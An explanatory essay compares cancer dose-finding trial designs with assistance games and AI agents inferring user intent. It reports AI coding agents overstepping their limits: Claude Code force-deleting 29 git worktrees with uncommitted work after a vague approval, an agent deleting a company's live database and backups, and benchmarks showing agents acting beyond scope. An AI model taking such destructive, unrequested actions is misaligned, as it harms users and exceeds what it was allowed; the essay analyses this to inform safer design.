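# Learning What People Want While Acting for Them: Lessons from Dose-Finding Trials

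## Two versions of one problem: the uncertain assistant and the first patients

A dose-finding trial gives a new drug to a small number of people to learn how much people can safely take. Doctors must pick a dose for each patient before they know the answer, then use the patient's reaction to help choose the next dose. People who build AI assistants face a similar problem. An assistant that can delete files or pay refunds has only partial information about the wishes of the person it acts for. Its actions help or harm that person and also reveal something about what the person wanted. Doctors have had written rules for their problem since the early 1970s, and AI researchers have had a formal statement of theirs since 2016.

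### A clean-up and a seventh patient

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an ordinary case. Gaubert, a software engineer, had about 30 git worktrees (separate working folders for one project), several of them holding unfinished work. Gaubert asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove a stale one. The agent did so, then offered to clean up the others that Gaubert no longer needed. Gaubert typed "Yeah go ahead", meaning roughly that the agent should work out which ones were stale and perhaps show a list. The agent ran a loop that removed all of them, with a flag that overrides git's refusal to delete a folder containing uncommitted changes. Gaubert lost 29 worktrees and all the uncommitted changes in them. Gaubert accepts part of the blame for agreeing without thinking about what the offer covered, after the agent had been reliable for weeks.

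Requests like this are common. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, includes the request "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two more examples, adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it set about deleting remote ones, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest-matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

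The harm can be much greater. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, read the episode as a case of unstated scope, because the task reportedly concerned a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) but the instruction did not confine the agent to it.

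Ji and colleagues also measured how often agents overstep. They wrote each of 69 routine server-maintenance tasks in 32 wordings, from explicit to vague, and had five pairings of model and agent software carry them out with confirmations switched off. When the agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or did more than the task needed 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the pairing. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent, because the agents often did nothing. Most of the models were small, so these rates may not carry over to the best current systems. For a comparison with medicine, it matters more that the agents barely reacted to the stakes, roughly as if a doctor ignored the size of the dose. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would spread to shared or live systems.

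In a fictional cancer trial that follows the most common dose-finding rules, the first three patients received 10 mg of a new drug, and none had a severe side effect. The next three received 20 mg, and one did, so the seventh patient will also get 20 mg. If all of the second three had been fine, the seventh would get 33 mg. If two of them had had severe side effects, the trial would probably have stopped before a seventh patient joined. The seventh patient's dose depends only on how the first six reacted, and the seventh patient's reaction will in turn help set the dose for the tenth.

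### Why cancer trials start with patients

Phase I trials, the first trials of a drug in people, aim to find a dose safe enough to study further. For a fairly harmless drug, researchers recruit healthy volunteers. Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, explain why this does not work for cancer. Any dose that might produce a response also carries a real risk of a severe toxic reaction, and a healthy volunteer has nothing to gain from taking it. Toxicity also tends to appear fairly soon, while benefit may take a long time to establish, so researchers can use toxicity to guide the dose.

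The patients have usually run out of standard treatments, according to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*. Fewer than 5 per cent of phase I cancer patients responded to the drug in the 1970s and 1980s, and between 5 and 20 per cent have responded over the past two decades, by the estimates in *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma*. The National Cancer Institute's *Phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants* describes an analysis of two decades of solid-tumour trials in which the risk of dying from the drug itself stayed under 1 per cent. Too high a dose injures the patient, and too low a dose leaves a very ill person taking a drug that has no chance of working.

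A trial's protocol, its written plan, must therefore define in advance which side effects are too severe to accept routinely. These are called dose-limiting toxicities. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) describes them as serious events that interfere with usual activities and need treatment. The maximum tolerated dose is the dose at which a chosen share of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity. This share is usually around 20 to 33 per cent, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*.

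A toxicity target as high as one patient in four or five rests on an assumption that Jaki and colleagues spell out, that a drug's effect on the cancer rises with its toxicity. The highest dose patients can tolerate would then also be the most effective one available to them. This assumption fits the older cell-killing drugs best. According to *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, "maximum tolerated dose" in North America means the dose that goes forward to the next phase, while elsewhere it means the level above that one.

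### The 3+3 rule

The simplest way to look for this dose is the 3+3 rule, which Jaki and colleagues trace to a pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Before the trial starts, the researchers fix a series of increasing doses. Traditionally, the dose rises by 100 per cent at the first step, then by 67, 50 and 40 per cent, and by 33 per cent at every later step, so a trial that starts at 10 mg goes on to 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg.

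1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose, entering them at least a week apart, and watch each one through the first cycle of treatment.
2. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If exactly one of the three has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Go up if all of the new three are free of it, which makes one in six. Otherwise stop.
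4. If two or more of the first three at a dose have one, stop.
5. After stopping, declare a maximum tolerated dose, commonly the level below the one that ended the trial.

In a common variation, the trial goes back down a level where step 4 would stop. Doctors can run all of this without a statistician, which is probably much of its appeal. Jaki and colleagues cite a count in which 96.7 per cent of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the rule. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that its share was still 74 per cent for 2020 to 2022.

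The rule yields fairly little information from each group of patients. When one patient in three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the best estimate of the true rate is 33 per cent, but Jaki and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 90.6 per cent. With two in six, the interval is still 4.3 to 77.7 per cent. The rule also has no explicit target for the toxicity rate, though Bartroff and Lai, following an earlier analysis by the statistician Barry Storer, take the implied target to be about a third.

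The rule holds only loosely to any target toxicity rate, as a short calculation shows. If the true rate at some dose is p, a trial that reaches this dose moves to a higher one with probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxicity, and the second is the chance that one of them does and the next three do not. When p is one half, the probability is 17 per cent, so about one trial in six would move up from a dose that harms half of patients. When p is 20 per cent, which many trials would consider acceptable, the probability is 71 per cent, so nearly three trials in ten would stop there and usually recommend a lower dose. Statisticians have since proposed designs that fit a model to all the results so far, and the best known is in *Continual reassessment method* (1990).

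### The assistance game

In AI research, a reward is a number that scores an outcome by how much someone wants it. Reward uncertainty is a system's uncertainty about which outcomes the person it serves would prefer. Claude Code could delete folders, but it was unclear which ones Gaubert wanted deleted.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this situation into a formal model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world, where θ (theta) is the person's hidden intent, s is the state of the world, a is the person's action and m is the machine's. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a, m; θ), but only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a set of possible values and a probability for each. Sharing the reward does not mean adopting the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and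 colleagues are clear that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should help with the coffee but not want any itself.

The machine's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its posterior is the set it holds after seeing what the person does. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an intent is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a person with this intent would have acted as the person did. Suppose an agent gives 90 per cent to "remove the stale worktrees" and 10 per cent to "remove everything". A user with either intent is about equally likely to type "Yeah go ahead", so this reply looks like permission but gives almost no information about which removal the user wants, and the probabilities stay at about 90 and 10 per cent. A user with the narrow intent might type "yes, all of them" one time in a hundred, and a user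 with the broad intent thirty times in a hundred. That reply would raise the probability of "remove everything" to about 77 per cent.

A trial can use the same arithmetic, with the toxicity rate at each dose as the unknown and each patient's reaction as the evidence, although the 3+3 rule has no explicit prior or posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine in their game can act as well as possible using only the posterior and the current state of the world, without the rest of the history.

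Users differ from patients in one respect, because a user can choose actions in order to teach the assistant, while a patient's body does not choose how it reacts to a dose. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A machine watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the machine starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the person makes two paperclips, and the machine assumes the person chose without considering how it would respond, its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, giving up 0.04 in value, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. However, how the machine interprets an action depends on its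 model of how the person behaves, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats as a distinctive feature of these games.

Later versions have moved closer to deployed assistants, and in one respect closer to trials. In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the reward for its action but cannot work out what reward another action would have brought. Trials have the same limitation, since nobody will find out how the seventh patient would have fared on 33 mg. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) expresses the intent in ordinary language and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user from the reward, which lets an assistant weigh asking a question against acting.

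### Matching the parts

The counterpart of dose can be called "exposure level", meaning how much a system may do unasked, for how many people, and how hard the result is to undo. Removing one stale worktree on request is a low exposure level, and force-deleting 29 worktrees after a vague reply is a much higher one.

| Dose-finding trial | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Patient | User |
| Dose | Exposure level |
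| Toxicity | Harm to the user or to others |
| Maximum tolerated dose | The limit of what the user would accept |
| Future patients | Future users, and the same user's later requests |
| The protocol's definition of a dose-limiting toxicity | Often nothing in writing |

The main difference is in the last row. Trial investigators mostly know what counts as harm, though they have had to revise their definitions too, and they are trying to find the dose at which it begins. An assistant is also unsure what counts as harm. A smaller difference is in the second row. A dose is a single number, and investigators assume that toxicity does not fall as the dose rises, while exposure has several components and no agreed way of adding them up.

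*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a customer-service example that helps separate the two kinds of doubt. An agent must decide whether to refund a customer who reports a defective product. Whether the product is defective is a fact about the world, much like the toxicity of a drug at 20 mg. How much the shop cares about its returns policy compared with the money is a matter of reward, which testing the product will not settle.

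Mistakes caused by the second kind of doubt are also harder to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models 48 tasks in several versions, with different parts of the instructions left vague or missing, and scored every version against the task's full set of intended limits. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that finished the job fell by 57.2 percentage points, and most runs stayed within the limits. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73.0. Some of that 73-point drop comes from the test's design, since agents can't reliably obey a rule they haven't been given and the tasks included tools they were not supposed to use. Whatever the cause, an agent that does not know the limits hands the user what looks like finished work, whereas one that does not know the goal tends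 to leave the job visibly unfinished.

Even an assistance game may assume too much. It lets the machine be unsure which reward function the person has, but it assumes that the person has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection. Gaubert typed three words to get a tidier folder, and may well have had no view about most of the 29 worktrees until they were gone.

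## Updating beliefs from each outcome

The 3+3 rule uses only the results from the current dose. When a trial moves up from 20 mg to 33 mg, the results at 10 and 20 mg no longer affect its decisions. In 1990 the statisticians O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses every result so far to choose each dose. This method is the closest that dose-finding comes to the updating in an assistance game.

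### A curve, a prior and a target

The method needs a curve that gives the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity at each dose. Before the trial, clinicians write down their best guess of this probability for every dose level, a list that statisticians call the skeleton. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the guesses rise from level to level. If the guess for a level is p, the toxicity rate at that level is p to the power b, where b is a single unknown number shared by all levels. When b is 1, the guesses are exactly right. Every dose is more toxic than the clinicians thought if b is below 1, and less toxic if b is above 1.

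The trial team gives each possible value of b a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each group of patients. The team then averages the curves, weighted by their posterior probabilities, to estimate the toxicity rate at each dose level. The next patients get the level whose estimate is closest to the target. At the end of the trial, the team declares the maximum tolerated dose to be the level that the next patient would have received.

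The method is meant to serve the patients in the trial as well as later ones. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) explain in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* that each patient gets the dose the team would have recommended if the trial had ended just before that patient joined. This rule is myopic because it ignores what the team would learn from a dose.

A curve with one adjustable number will not match a real drug at every dose. *Continual reassessment method* requires only that it come reasonably close to the truth around the target. The design keeps sending patients to doses near the target, so most of the data come from the part of the curve that needs to be accurate.

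### The calculation by hand

Suppose a trial has five dose levels, with initial toxicity guesses of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 per cent, and a target of 25 per cent. To keep the sums short, suppose also that b can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, each with a prior probability of one third, though a real trial would use a continuous range. At level 3, these values give toxicity rates of 45, 20 and 4 per cent, which average 23 per cent. This is closer to the target than the average at any other level, so the first three patients get level 3.

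Suppose one of the three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. The probability of exactly one toxicity in three patients is 3p(1 − p)², which is 0.41 if b is 0.5, 0.38 if b is 1 and 0.11 if b is 2. Dividing each by their total gives posterior probabilities of about 45, 42 and 12 per cent. The new estimate for level 3 is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.04, or about 29 per cent. This is still the estimate closest to 25 per cent, so the next group stays at level 3.

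| Toxicities among three patients at level 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patient | 9% | 14% | 23% | 35% | 49% | Level 3 |
| None | 4% | 7% | 14% | 25% | 38% | Level 4 |
| One | 12% | 19% | 29% | 43% | 56% | Level 3 |
| Two | 18% | 26% | 39% | 53% | 66% | Level 2 |
| Three | 21% | 30% | 43% | 57% | 69% | Level 1 |

The estimated risk of toxicity at level 5 ranges from 38 to 69 per cent depending on how three people reacted at level 3, even though nobody has received level 5. The 3+3 rule doesn't estimate risk at untried levels. It would stop after two toxicities in three people, whereas this trial moves down a level and continues updating the estimates.

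Small choices in the set-up change the doses. Wheeler and colleagues mention a more cautious version that picks the level closest to the target without exceeding it. In this example, the next group would then drop to level 2 after one toxicity and to level 1 after two.

### The record of 53 trials

*Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) reviewed 53 cancer trials, published between January 2003 and September 2013, that used the method or a closely related one. On average, 18 per cent of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, compared with 36 per cent of those treated above the maximum tolerated dose. About 39 per cent of patients received the maximum tolerated dose, and 74 per cent received either that dose or one within a single level of it.

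*Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods* (Iasonos and Wages, 2020) gives more detail on the same trials. The 18 per cent toxicity rate was well below the 26 per cent that the trials accepted on average, partly because 41 per cent of patients received less than the maximum tolerated dose. Another 19 per cent, or about five people per trial, received more. Twelve of the 53 trials used a variant that also limits the probability of an overdose.

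These figures are reassuring about safety but weaker evidence that the method finds the right dose. Nobody knows the true maximum tolerated dose in a real trial, so the review used the dose each trial declared. A trial that settled early on the wrong dose and then recommended it would count as having treated most of its patients at the right dose. The review also covers only published trials, has no comparison group, and has one of the method's inventors as an author.

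In trials of drugs that act on specific molecular targets, an average of four patients per trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose under a modified continual reassessment method, compared with nine under the 3+3 rule, according to *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*. However, only six trials used the modified method. Raw toxicity rates would not be a fair comparison either, because the designs have different target rates. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, the continual reassessment method usually aims for toxicity in 20 to 30 per cent of patients, while the 3+3 rule usually accepts it in one patient in six.

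Accuracy is clearer in simulated trials, because the researcher sets which dose is right. Iasonos and Wages report 18 scenarios with 20 to 30 patients each, in which the method picked the right dose 59.5 per cent of the time on average. A benchmark given each simulated patient's exact tolerance picked it 65.5 per cent of the time. The method therefore achieves most of the accuracy possible with so few patients, and even perfect knowledge of 25 people's tolerances would often lead to the wrong dose.

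### Two toxicities, then a higher dose

Iasonos and Wages count three of the 53 trials as problematic. *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer, 2008) re-analyses the best known of these. In that trial, three patients received 1 mg, four received 2.5 mg, five received 5 mg and four received 10 mg. None of these 16 had a dose-limiting toxicity. The researchers then skipped two levels and gave the next two patients 25 mg, and both had dose-limiting toxicities. The calculation gave 40 mg as the next dose.

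This happened because of the skeleton, in which the clinicians had guessed a toxicity rate of 5 per cent at 25 mg, 17 per cent at 40 mg and 30 per cent at 50 mg. After 16 patients without toxicity, the estimate for 50 mg fell from 30 to 5 per cent, and after the two toxicities it rose to 47. In this family of curves, a rate of 47 per cent at 50 mg implies about 33 per cent at 40 mg, close to the target, but only about 15 per cent at 25 mg, where both patients had just reacted badly. No curve in the family fitted all the results well. A curve with a rate of 50 per cent at 25 mg would also have 43 per cent at 10 mg and 34 per cent at 1 mg, and the results from the first 16 patients made those rates very unlikely.

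The team put the trial on hold. Oron and Hoff (2012) report in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* that the researchers then switched to a curve with two adjustable numbers and penalized toxicity more heavily when choosing a dose. The new calculation gave 20 mg. Nine more patients received that dose, two of them had a dose-limiting toxicity, and it became the recommended dose.

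Defenders of the method blame the skeleton, which put the tolerated dose at 50 mg. The trial began at 1 mg, so for 16 patients the doses were far below the estimate. Statisticians call a design coherent if it never raises the dose straight after a toxicity. Oron and Hoff explain that the one-parameter method has been proved coherent only for trials that start at the method's own best estimate. Iasonos and Wages present a replay with a skeleton that meets this condition, and in it the dose does fall after each toxicity. But the new skeleton doesn't fix the final recommendation. The replay assumes that patients always react badly at 25 mg and never at lower doses, yet the calculation keeps returning to 25 mg and ends by recommending it, even though all four hypothetical patients given that dose had a toxicity.

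A more flexible curve has its own drawback, which is that the trial can get stuck at a low dose. Iasonos and Wages give the example of NeuSTART, which had a target of 10 per cent. None of three patients had a toxicity at level 1, and one of three did at level 2. After that, a two-parameter curve would keep every later patient at level 1, whatever happened there. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, shows how this happens in a simpler case with no fixed curve. The target is 20 per cent, neither of two patients has a toxicity at level 1, and one of two does at level 2. The estimate for level 2 is now 50 per cent, so the trial goes back to level 1. It stays there because good results at level 1 cannot lower the estimate for level 2, and nobody gets level 2 again. If the true rate at level 2 is exactly 20 per cent, this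 happens at least 36 per cent of the time.

A rigid curve can make results at one dose count too much toward estimates at other doses, and a looser one may make them count too little. An AI assistant faces the same choice when it uses a user's approval of many small actions to judge a larger one. Gaubert's coding agent had been reliable for weeks before it deleted 29 folders. Those weeks of small edits are evidence about small edits, and how much we can infer from them about bulk deletion depends almost entirely on the curve someone assumed beforehand.

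### The first few patients count most

The Neuenschwander trial had an awkward starting curve, but bad luck can also make the method go wrong with ordinary settings. Oron and Hoff simulated 1,000 trials under each of several assumed truths, with 32 patients in groups of two, six dose levels and a target of 30 per cent. In one scenario, an average of about 8.5 of the 15 groups after the first received the true maximum tolerated dose, but in 14 per cent of the runs two groups or fewer did. In another scenario, the trials started at the correct dose, and a fifth of them moved off it immediately and never returned.

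Oron and Hoff then kept one fixed set of 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they arrived. The spread between runs was almost as large as before, because the first few results determine which doses the next patients get, and therefore which doses the trial collects data on. Half of the runs had settled on a dose by the eighth group, giving it to five groups in a row, and 80 to 90 per cent had done so by the twelfth. Runs that settled early were no more clearly right than runs that settled late. This counts against the view, held by supporters of the method, that settling is a strength because it shows that the data clearly favour one dose.

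Oron and Hoff found the pattern in real studies too. In one with a target of 10 per cent, the first patient had a toxicity at level 3, and the trial dropped to level 1. It stayed there even though ten patients had no toxicity, because the design required 14 in a row without one before trying level 2. In a prostate cancer trial, the early luck was good. Six patients at level 3 had no toxicity, and the trial jumped straight to level 6, where three of four patients had toxicities. It then dropped to level 4, where five of six had them, and returned to level 3, where three of six more patients had them. In total, half of the 22 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. The researchers recommended level 3, although a recalculation by Oron and Hoff showed that the model would have selected level 2, which no patient had received.

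The choice of prior also affects how often the method finds the right dose. When that dose was the highest of the six, the method found it in 7, 29 or 41 per cent of runs, depending on which of three priors was used with the same skeleton.

Oron and Hoff prefer an older design that adjusts the dose using only the results from the latest group of two patients. It goes up a level if neither patient has a toxicity, and down a level otherwise. After 32 patients, it picked the right dose in 45 to 63 per cent of simulated trials, depending on the scenario, against 29 to 68 per cent for the continual reassessment method, and its results varied much less from one trial to another. However, it can give any one dose to no more than about half of the groups, except at the ends of the range, so it spreads patients over doses that the team already suspects are wrong. Oron and Hoff say they have no theoretical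 proof of the variability they found, only simulations and plausible reasons for it.

An assistant that learns about one user is more exposed to this problem than a trial is. If the user reverses a change they didn't ask for on the first day, the assistant may stop making changes of that kind and never learn that the user would have welcomed most of them. The 10 per cent trial's team suggested giving older results less weight. Oron and Hoff consider the fix's properties unclear, but it makes more sense for a user, whose wishes change, than for a drug.

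### Does harm rise with exposure?

All of these curves assume that a higher dose never carries a lower risk of toxicity. O'Quigley and Conaway explain this by supposing that each patient has a threshold dose, and would have a toxicity at that dose or any higher one but not at a lower one. The curve then gives the share of people whose threshold is at or below each dose.

The assumption that toxicity rises with dose holds fairly well across cancer drugs, and statisticians keep it even when they drop almost every other assumption about the curve. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) replaces the fixed curve with many small decision trees that can take nearly any shape, but never lets estimated toxicity fall as the dose rises. In simulations on seven curves, the tree methods had the smallest average error on four, all of them nonlinear.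 Assuming the wrong shape evidently causes error, but every method compared assumed a rising curve, so the simulations provide little evidence about trials where toxicity doesn't rise with dose.

Harm to a user rises less reliably with the exposure level. An agent that moves half a database to a new server may leave its user worse off than one that moves all of it or none. Exposure also has several components, so it is not obvious whether one permanent deletion is a higher level of exposure than a hundred edits that the user can undo.

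Trials of drug combinations have the same difficulty, since more of one drug and less of another could be either safer or more dangerous. For these trials, Iasonos and Wages describe a version of the method that uses several one-parameter curves, and they report that it generally does better than modelling each drug and the interaction in full. An assistant's designer could similarly list a few plausible orders of exposure and use users' reactions to judge which fits best.

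The harder problem is that what users want may not depend on the size of the action in any orderly way. A patient who can take 33 mg can also take 20 mg, but a user who is happy to see 20 old branches deleted may be furious about losing one particular branch, which no curve from small actions to large ones would predict.

### Patients who differ and users who differ

The method allows patients' thresholds to vary by any amount, but it assumes that the next patient comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones and that nothing else known about this patient matters. Suppose half of the patients are frail and have a 40 per cent risk of toxicity at some dose, while the other half have a 10 per cent risk. The average risk is 25 per cent, exactly on target, but the dose is too high for the frail patients and too low for the others. Fitting a separate curve for each group would fix this, but a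 typical trial in the 53-trial review had usable toxicity results from only about 25 patients.

Developers of AI systems have far more data and often make a stronger assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants, people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a model that scores each answer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes everyone who gives feedback has the same underlying preferences, and that ignoring differences between people biases the estimated scores.

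Suppose six users in ten mildly prefer that an assistant delete old files without asking, with a score difference of 2, and the other four strongly prefer that it ask first, with a difference of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group chooses deletion 88 per cent of the time and the second less than 1 per cent of the time, so deletion wins 53 per cent of all comparisons. A model with one score per option will therefore rank deletion first, even though the average score difference across all users is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.8, which favours asking. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses errors of this kind, finds that they can have perverse effects on a model's behaviour, and looks for methods that recover the true average.

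Sometimes no set of scores will fit users' preferences. Suppose a third of users rank archiving files first, deleting them second and leaving them alone last. Another third rank deleting first, leaving second and archiving last, and the rest rank leaving first, archiving second and deleting last. Two thirds then prefer archiving to deleting, two thirds prefer deleting to leaving, and two thirds prefer leaving to archiving. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies what happens to training when preferences cannot be written as differences between scores, a question that had received little attention.

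The obvious remedy is to model people separately. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), separate reward models matched the preferences of each group of workers better than a shared one. This preliminary work tested only how well the models predicted known preferences, not the answers an assistant would write. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a model trained on many people to infer a new person's reward from a handful of choices. The method reduces these choices to an average and applies one fixed linear step to it. The true relation is curved, so no such step can be exactly right for every possible person, even after an unlimited number of choices. Similarly, adding patients to a dose-finding trial does not guarantee the right dose when the skeleton is wrong.

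### When the model of the user is wrong

In an assistance game, the machine's model of how a person with a given intent would behave plays the role of the dose-toxicity curve. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how accurate that model has to be. They proved that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those conditions hold, improving the model by studying how people actually behave steadily lowers the limit on the reward error.

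People often choose something because of what it leads to, and a system learning from their choices could make the ordinary mistake of treating the means as the goal. For example, a user may keep picking the plan that frees disk space only because the software will not build without that space, and the system could conclude that free disk space is the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) builds a simple example in which even a slight confusion of this sort leads to severe misalignment, though one constructed example does not show how common the problem is.

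A second difficulty is that what a model learns can depend on which comparisons were collected. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the language model cannot represent the true reward, training finds the nearest reward it can represent, and "nearest" depends on how often each pair of answers appeared in the data. The trained model can reverse people's preferences or score worse on average than it did before training. A dose-finding trial is partly protected against this because it gathers most of its data near the target dose. Comparisons collected in advance are not focused in this way, and they may include few of the pairs that matter most to a particular user.

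Users also change while the system is learning about them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a person who is still working out how to get what they want. Knowing that the person's choices improve over time is generally not enough to recover all of their preferences, because the choices may reveal too little about the options they reject. Stronger guarantees exist if mistakes become less likely, in a particular regular way, as they get worse. But the person would need to know the value of every option perfectly to follow that pattern exactly, and few people who are still learning know this.

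*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which wrong models of behaviour a reward-learning method can tolerate, and concludes that designers will never realistically eliminate such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Some rules that do not depend on the model are therefore worth having. Cheung notes that trial designers commonly enforce coherence with a rule outside the model, which forbids a higher dose straight after a toxicity whatever the estimate. An assistant could similarly be barred from taking a broader action of the same kind straight after the user has objected to one or undone it. In the Neuenschwander trial, such a rule would have blocked the 40 mg dose but not the jump from 10 to 25 mg, which followed 16 patients without a toxicity.

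## Weighing the present case against what it teaches

A myopic rule such as the continual reassessment method chooses the dose that looks best for the next patient, even when another dose would provide more information and could lead to better doses for later patients. Bartroff and Lai call this conflict the dilemma between treatment and experimentation.

An assistant that tidies mailboxes can face the same dilemma. Suppose it can either add labels, which is worth 6 points to any user, or archive whatever looks finished, which is worth 10 points if users like it and nothing if they don't. All users feel the same way, and the assistant puts the chance that they like archiving at 30 per cent. Archiving is then worth 3 points on average, so a myopic assistant, which considers only the current mailbox, always adds labels and never learns whether users like archiving. Trying it once scores 3 points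 less than labelling on average, but shows whether users like it. If they do, each later mailbox gains 4 points, so the average gain is 1.2 points per later mailbox. The trial is worthwhile if at least three more mailboxes will follow.

### One score for the whole trial

Bartroff and Lai put both sides of the dilemma into one formula. The total risk of a trial with n patients is

E[ h(x₁, η) + h(x₂, η) + … + h(xₙ, η) + g(η̂, η) ]

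Here η (eta) is the true maximum tolerated dose, xᵢ is the dose given to patient i, and h is the loss from giving that patient that dose. η̂ is the trial's final estimate of η, and g is the loss from any error in that estimate. E means the average over everything the team doesn't know, including the drug's toxicity and the patients' reactions.

In a trial of 24 people, the seventh patient's dose affects this sum through that patient's own loss, the final estimate, and the losses of patients 8 to 24, whose doses depend on the seventh patient's reaction. A myopic rule minimises only the seventh patient's own loss. The continual reassessment method follows such a rule and penalises overdoses and underdoses equally. Escalation with overdose control, a later design, is also myopic but penalises overdoses more heavily.

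In principle, the team could find the best plan by working backwards. It would first find the best dose for the last patient, for every state of knowledge it might have reached by then, and use those answers to find the best dose for the patient before, and so on back to the first. With six dose levels and a yes-or-no toxicity result, 24 patients can produce about 417 million different tallies. Bartroff and Lai allow any dose within a range and use a curve with two unknown numbers, so there are infinitely many possible states of knowledge and the exact calculation is infeasible.

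### Simulating ahead, and mixing two doses

Their first remedy is to simulate the rest of the trial before each choice, a technique called rollout.

1. Take a candidate dose for the next patient.
2. Simulate that patient's reaction from the current probabilities, and update them.
3. Treat all the remaining simulated patients by a simple myopic rule, here escalation with overdose control.
4. Add up the losses, repeat many times and take the average.
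5. Do the same for the other candidates, and give the real patient the one with the lowest average.

The team repeats all of this after each real result. If the calculations are exact and the model is right, rollout never has a higher expected total risk than the simple rule inside it. But one simulated 24-patient trial took 49 minutes on a desktop computer of the time, compared with 0.12 seconds for overdose control alone. About two minutes per dose would be practical in a real trial, but statisticians first test a design on thousands of simulated trials, and 2,000 of them would take one such computer 68 days.

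The second remedy is quicker. It takes a weighted average of the dose that is best for this patient and the dose that would reveal most about how steeply toxicity rises. If the best dose is 250 mg, the most informative is 350 mg and the weight on learning is 10 per cent, the patient gets 260 mg. Bartroff and Lai chose the weight using a simple formula based on the remaining uncertainty about the tolerated dose, which they fitted to the doses that rollout had picked.

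In a ten-patient example, their first formula set the weight at 11.6 per cent at the start and 9.6 per cent at complete certainty, so uncertainty hardly affected it. They then used this mixed design as the simple rule in a second rollout and fitted the formula again. The weight now started at 22 per cent and reached zero once the uncertainty had fallen by about a quarter. This version lowered the total risk from 0.75 to 0.71 and the share of patients overdosed from 38 per cent to 28. It seems better to experiment more at the start and then stop.

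### Results with 24 patients

Bartroff and Lai compared the designs by simulating 2,000 trials of each. The simulated trials tested 5-fluorouracil, a drug for colon tumours, with a target toxicity rate of one third. Their loss function is three times as large for a dose above the tolerated dose as for one equally far below it, and they measure the final error by its square.

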